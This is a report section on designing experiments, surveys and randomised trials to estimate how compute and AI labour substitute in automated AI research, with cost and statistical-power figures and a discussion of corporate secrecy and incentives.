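An experiment could measure research output with baseline inputs, with compute doubled, with labour doubled and with both doubled. Under the CES formula, these four outcomes are enough to find λ, σ and the weight γ. If σ is 1, the compute-doubled output times the labour-doubled output equals the baseline output times the both-doubled output. If σ is below 1, the first product is smaller, because extra labour achieves less without extra compute. If σ is above 1, it is larger. The separate effects of doubling compute and doubling labour also show how much weight each input has.

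The table shows what to expect with a λ of 0.6 and equal weights. The baseline gain is 100 in each case.

| Compute | AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2× | 1× | 119 | 123 | 126 |
| 1× | 2× | 119 | 123 | 126 |
| 2× | 2× | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| 1× | 16× | 146 | 230 | 316 |

Doubling inputs is a good way to measure λ but a poor way to measure σ, because very different values of σ produce almost the same results. Suppose the gains of identical teams typically differ by 30%. An experimenter would then need about 570 teams in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 at the 5% significance level. If baseline teams cost $1,000 each, split evenly between compute and labour, the total would be $3.4 million.

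If the labour increase were 16-fold instead of twofold, about 65 teams per group would be enough. Adding a fifth group with twice as much of both inputs would preserve the direct estimate of λ, accurate to within about 0.15, and the whole experiment would cost about $1.4 million. If a baseline team needed the $10,000 that METR spent on its longest runs, the experiment would cost ten times as much.

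All teams must have the same deadline. If some got twice the resources by working for two weeks instead of one, they would make more progress even if parallel work added nothing, and the estimate of λ would be too high. Agents may also run out of improvements they can find. Extra copies would then achieve little even if their work didn't overlap, which would look like a low λ. Recording progress every few hours would help distinguish a shortage of improvements from overlapping work.

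The biggest limitation is probably that the models are small. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." An experiment on a problem that needs so little compute could give compute too little weight and make an explosion look more likely than it is.

The experiment could test this by giving some teams the same chips but a model ten times larger to improve. If they found nearly as many improvements as teams working on the original model, by extrapolating from small tests, experiments wouldn't have to grow with frontier models. If they found only a tenth as many, Whitfill and Wu's low estimate of σ would look more credible than their high one. Repeating the test with stronger agents would show whether extrapolation improves as AI does, which the software feedback loop depends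 on if σ is low.

The same set-up could measure β. If some teams start from a version of the program that is already twice as efficient, their gain should be 2^(−β) times that of the others. Public code is unsuitable because the agents' training data may include later improvements to it. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, some appeared to use such improvements. A company could avoid this problem by using unpublished code.

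A week is also short for research. An invention as valuable as the Muon training method might take months and come from one team in hundreds, so the average gain over a week could miss much of what drives progress.

### Surveys and trials with people

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the cheapest substitute for a randomised experiment is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A manager might answer 25%, 40% and 90%. These answers imply a σ below 1, because 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75 is less than 1.9, and a λ of about 0.93, because 2^0.93 ≈ 1.9. If the last answer had been 75%, σ would be 1. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by more than this 15-point difference, so such a survey can give only a rough indication.

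To estimate ε(R,C), Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that compares more capable AI with less capable AI, rather than AI with no AI. This would also avoid some of the recruitment problems in METR's second trial, where many developers didn't want to work without AI. That trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, which probably also made recruitment harder, and METR thinks it missed some of the most active AI users.

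In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, every participant received either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 at random and had eight hours of working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster.

Suppose a trial like this compared two models four ECI points apart, and people with the stronger one made 20% more progress. Each point would then add about 4.6% to the rate of progress. Because that rate grows with R^λ, a λ of 0.6 would mean each point adds about 7.6% to research effort, half the 15% threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. A set task stops participants from choosing work that suits AI, but it also leaves out any benefit they would get from changing what they work on.

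### Secrecy and incentives

Companies have reasons to keep the most useful data to themselves. Figures on training compute and spending can reveal strategy to competitors. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong scores on research tasks for marketing and recruiting, but weak scores may never appear. A company may also prefer to report high productivity gains if it wants investment, or low ones if it fears regulation.

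Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, possibly for release as industry-wide totals. For g_R, a total could be more useful than one company's figures, because it would include research at competitors whose ideas the company uses. But a total would hide differences between companies that could help estimate σ.

Some confidential sharing already happens. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR unpublished results from internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, along with the questions from a staff survey.

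A company could lose less than it seems by randomising real research budgets. It could randomise as little as 1% of its research compute. Teams would still use the randomised compute for research, so the company would lose only the difference in value between a random allocation and its preferred one. But managers in a close race with competitors may refuse to delay an important project even by a few weeks.

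AI companies that don't run experiments could still learn from changes they didn't plan. If a data centre opens three months late, some teams get less compute for reasons unrelated to how promising their work is. A company that kept dated records of each team's staff, compute and results could compare those teams with the rest.
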